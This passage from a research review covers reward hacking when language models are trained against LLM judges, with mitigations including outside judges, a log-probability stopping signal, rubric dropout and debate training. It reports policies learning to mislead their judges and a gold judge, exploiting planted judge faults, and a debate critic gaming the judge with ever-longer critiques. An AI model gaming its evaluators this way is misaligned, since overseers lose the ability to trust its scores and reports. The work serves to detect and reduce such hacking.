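The policies are also small. The researchers repeated the tests with Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge, comparing the best checkpoint from each run. Ratings did better in three of four comparisons, and batching did better in two. Putting the verdict before the critique also did better in three of four, but by less than a point each time, and it did worse in the fourth by 3.5 points.

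No human assessed the answers or the verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B graded the final answers, supplied one of the three votes behind the reference verdicts, and decided whether critiques supported verdicts. It also belongs to the same family as the stronger training judge. A policy that learned to produce answers that GPT-OSS models rate highly would score well even if its answers had not improved.

#### Using the judge without training

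Zhang and colleagues also used judges to improve answers without further training the policies that wrote them. Choosing the best of four answers raised the average score by 7.8 points, and choosing the best of 40 raised it by 17.2. One round of revision with the judge's feedback raised scores in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Beam search, in which the judge repeatedly picks the most promising partial answers, was less reliable. On science questions, Llama-3.1-8B always scored lower with beam search than the 55.1 it scored by answering directly.

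These gains are much larger than the differences between ways of asking the judge during training. However, the judge had access to the rubric that the final grader used. Ordinary users' questions don't come with a rubric, so the gains would probably be smaller in practice.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale studied reasoning judges by comparing each one with a known standard, a strong model (GPT-OSS-120B) that they treated as the gold judge. The gold judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. They then trained policies on the smaller judges' rewards and had the gold judge assess those policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

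Non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning and scores (distillation). They were then trained with reinforcement learning, which mainly made malformed replies less common. For both kinds of judge, the policy's reward was the mean of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one.

With non-reasoning judges, every policy eventually learned to hack the reward. Most reached the maximum reward of 9 from the judge that trained them, while the gold judge's scores rose and then collapsed. With larger training judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and collapsed later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the collapse. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

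The results for reasoning judges looked much better. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge (Krippendorff's alpha) and what happened to the policies trained against it.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Rose, then collapsed |
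| Qwen3-4B, distilled reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning without distillation | 0.86 | Rose, then collapsed |

Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set didn't predict the outcome of training. The smallest judge in the table agreed with the gold judge less than the 14-billion-parameter judge did, yet the gold judge much preferred the policies trained against the smallest judge. Rubrics written by the gold judge further raised the larger judge's agreement but made no difference to the hacking.

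Reasoning judges did well only when they learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned at length. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning led to severe hacking. Those that wrote about 200 did better, and those that wrote about 980 did best. Policies trained against a distilled judge with only 1.7 billion parameters still declined, though less than those trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

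When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies with the highest scores had learned to mislead the judges instead of getting better at the task. The misled judges included the much stronger gold judge and GPT-4.1, which a public benchmark uses as a judge. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions didn't solve the problem.

The gold judge's rising scores in the table therefore show only that policies trained with reasoning judges learned to score well with the gold judge, not that they were better policies. Distillation may be part of the reason. A judge that has learned to reason like the gold judge is likely to share its errors, so an answer that one wrongly scores highly will tend to get a high score from the other. Policies trained with the undistilled judges got undeserved high scores only from their own judge, and the gold judge gave them low scores.

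### Evaluators outside the training loop

A developer needs some measure of quality that training doesn't reward. The usual choice is a second judge from a different model family. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same test answers. Sonnet costs at least 20 times more per token than GPT-4o-mini, so it didn't supply the rewards.

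On the hard part of HealthBench, the outside judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On ResearchQA, the outside judge's score fell further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%. If one judge were just stricter than the other, their scores would still rise and fall together, so scores that move in opposite directions are a warning sign. However, the outside judge's errors could also change as the answers change.

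Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the same divergence one criterion at a time. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three outside judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Overall quality, rated without a rubric on a seven-point scale, fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weaker judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the stronger one.

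Even training against the stronger judge led to a loss that outside judges using the same rubric could not detect. An outside judge should therefore assess some answers without the rubric. Choosing a judge from a different model family does not guarantee an independent check either, since judges from different developers often make the same mistakes.

General benchmarks are unreliable for detecting reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known faults in a judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 to its score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or a set format. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the judge's score excluding the bonus stalled or fell. Among the policies trained on instruction following, the worst affected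 scored 23.7 on a test of that skill, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with an LLM judge, the same affected policy scored 10.5 and the policy trained without the bonus scored 8.5, so a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have picked the policy that was worse at following instructions.

In Liu and colleagues' study, people reading about 100 answers caught what every automatic measure had missed. A sample of that size is enough to find common problems. If a fault appears in 5% of answers, the chance of finding at least one example among 100 is 99.4%. For a fault in 1% of answers, the chance is only 63%, so it makes sense to start with the highest-reward answers, which are the most likely to contain a successful exploit. Readers also need to know the subject, because a fluent medical error may convince a layperson as easily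 as it convinces the judge.

### Knowing when to stop

In many of these runs the policy improves before it declines, so stopping at the right moment would avoid most of the damage. The reward can't be used to find that moment. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the training judge's score was still at or near its highest at the last checkpoint, long after the outside judges' scores had peaked. Stopping after a fixed number of steps doesn't work either, because hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478 in the runs with planted faults. It tended to begin sooner when the planted feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones early in training.

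An outside judge can supply a stopping point if the developer can afford to run one regularly. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 test questions.
2. Calculate the average log probability per token that the policy gives these answers when the rubric is in the prompt.
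3. Calculate it again for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the first figure from the second.

The result is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without being shown the rubric, what it would write with it. In all four main runs, the result correlated with the outside judges' scores at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of them.

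The signal can show that the policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric is bad. In the runs with the stronger judge, the gap was still closing at the end, so a developer following the signal would have continued training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Changing the judge or the rubric during training

A fixed judge makes a fixed set of mistakes that the policy can learn to exploit, so another approach is to keep changing what the policy has to satisfy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows the growth of reward hacking, but that each round helps less than the one before. GRPO makes such changes easy to introduce between training steps because it only compares answers from the same group.

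Yang and colleagues vary the rubric instead. Their method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random subset of the criteria, usually 30% or 50% of them, each time the policy answers a prompt. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The judge still assesses the full rubric in one call and a program discards the verdicts on the removed criteria, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

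Randomly removing criteria is meant to keep an answer from relying on any one of them. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 1 point before GRPO rescales the rewards. One gets its whole lead from a single criterion, and the other gains 0.1 on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 0.5. The first is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.16. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvement than from a gain on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have proved that it explains their results.

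Using 50% dropout raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average late-training score from the outside judge by 2.0 points on HealthBench and 7.0 on ResearchQA. Removing 60% of the criteria on the medical task did slightly worse than removing none. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because, at a 50% dropout rate, a requirement that appears twice is removed completely only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50% and further improved the results at every model size.

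Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without it. The peaks were similar, at 31.5% with dropout and 31.2% without it on HealthBench. A developer who could stop training at the peak would therefore gain little from dropout, which is most useful to those who can't identify the peak. Each condition was run only once, so the smaller differences may be chance.

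A more ambitious approach gives the judge help that improves along with the policy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. A weaker model, Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and decided whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so each gained only at the other's expense.

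Without the critic, the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate during training, and the policy's accuracy peaked early and then fell. The critic kept both accurate for much longer. It also raised the policy's peak accuracy on held-out problems from 72.6% to 74.7%, about 45% of the way to the 77.3% reached when the reward came from the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because without correct answers a developer wouldn't know which checkpoint to keep.

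Part of that stability may come from slower training. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the policy had less opportunity to exploit the judge in the same number of steps. Slower training does not explain the higher peak as easily.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which kept the contest balanced but prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated errors.
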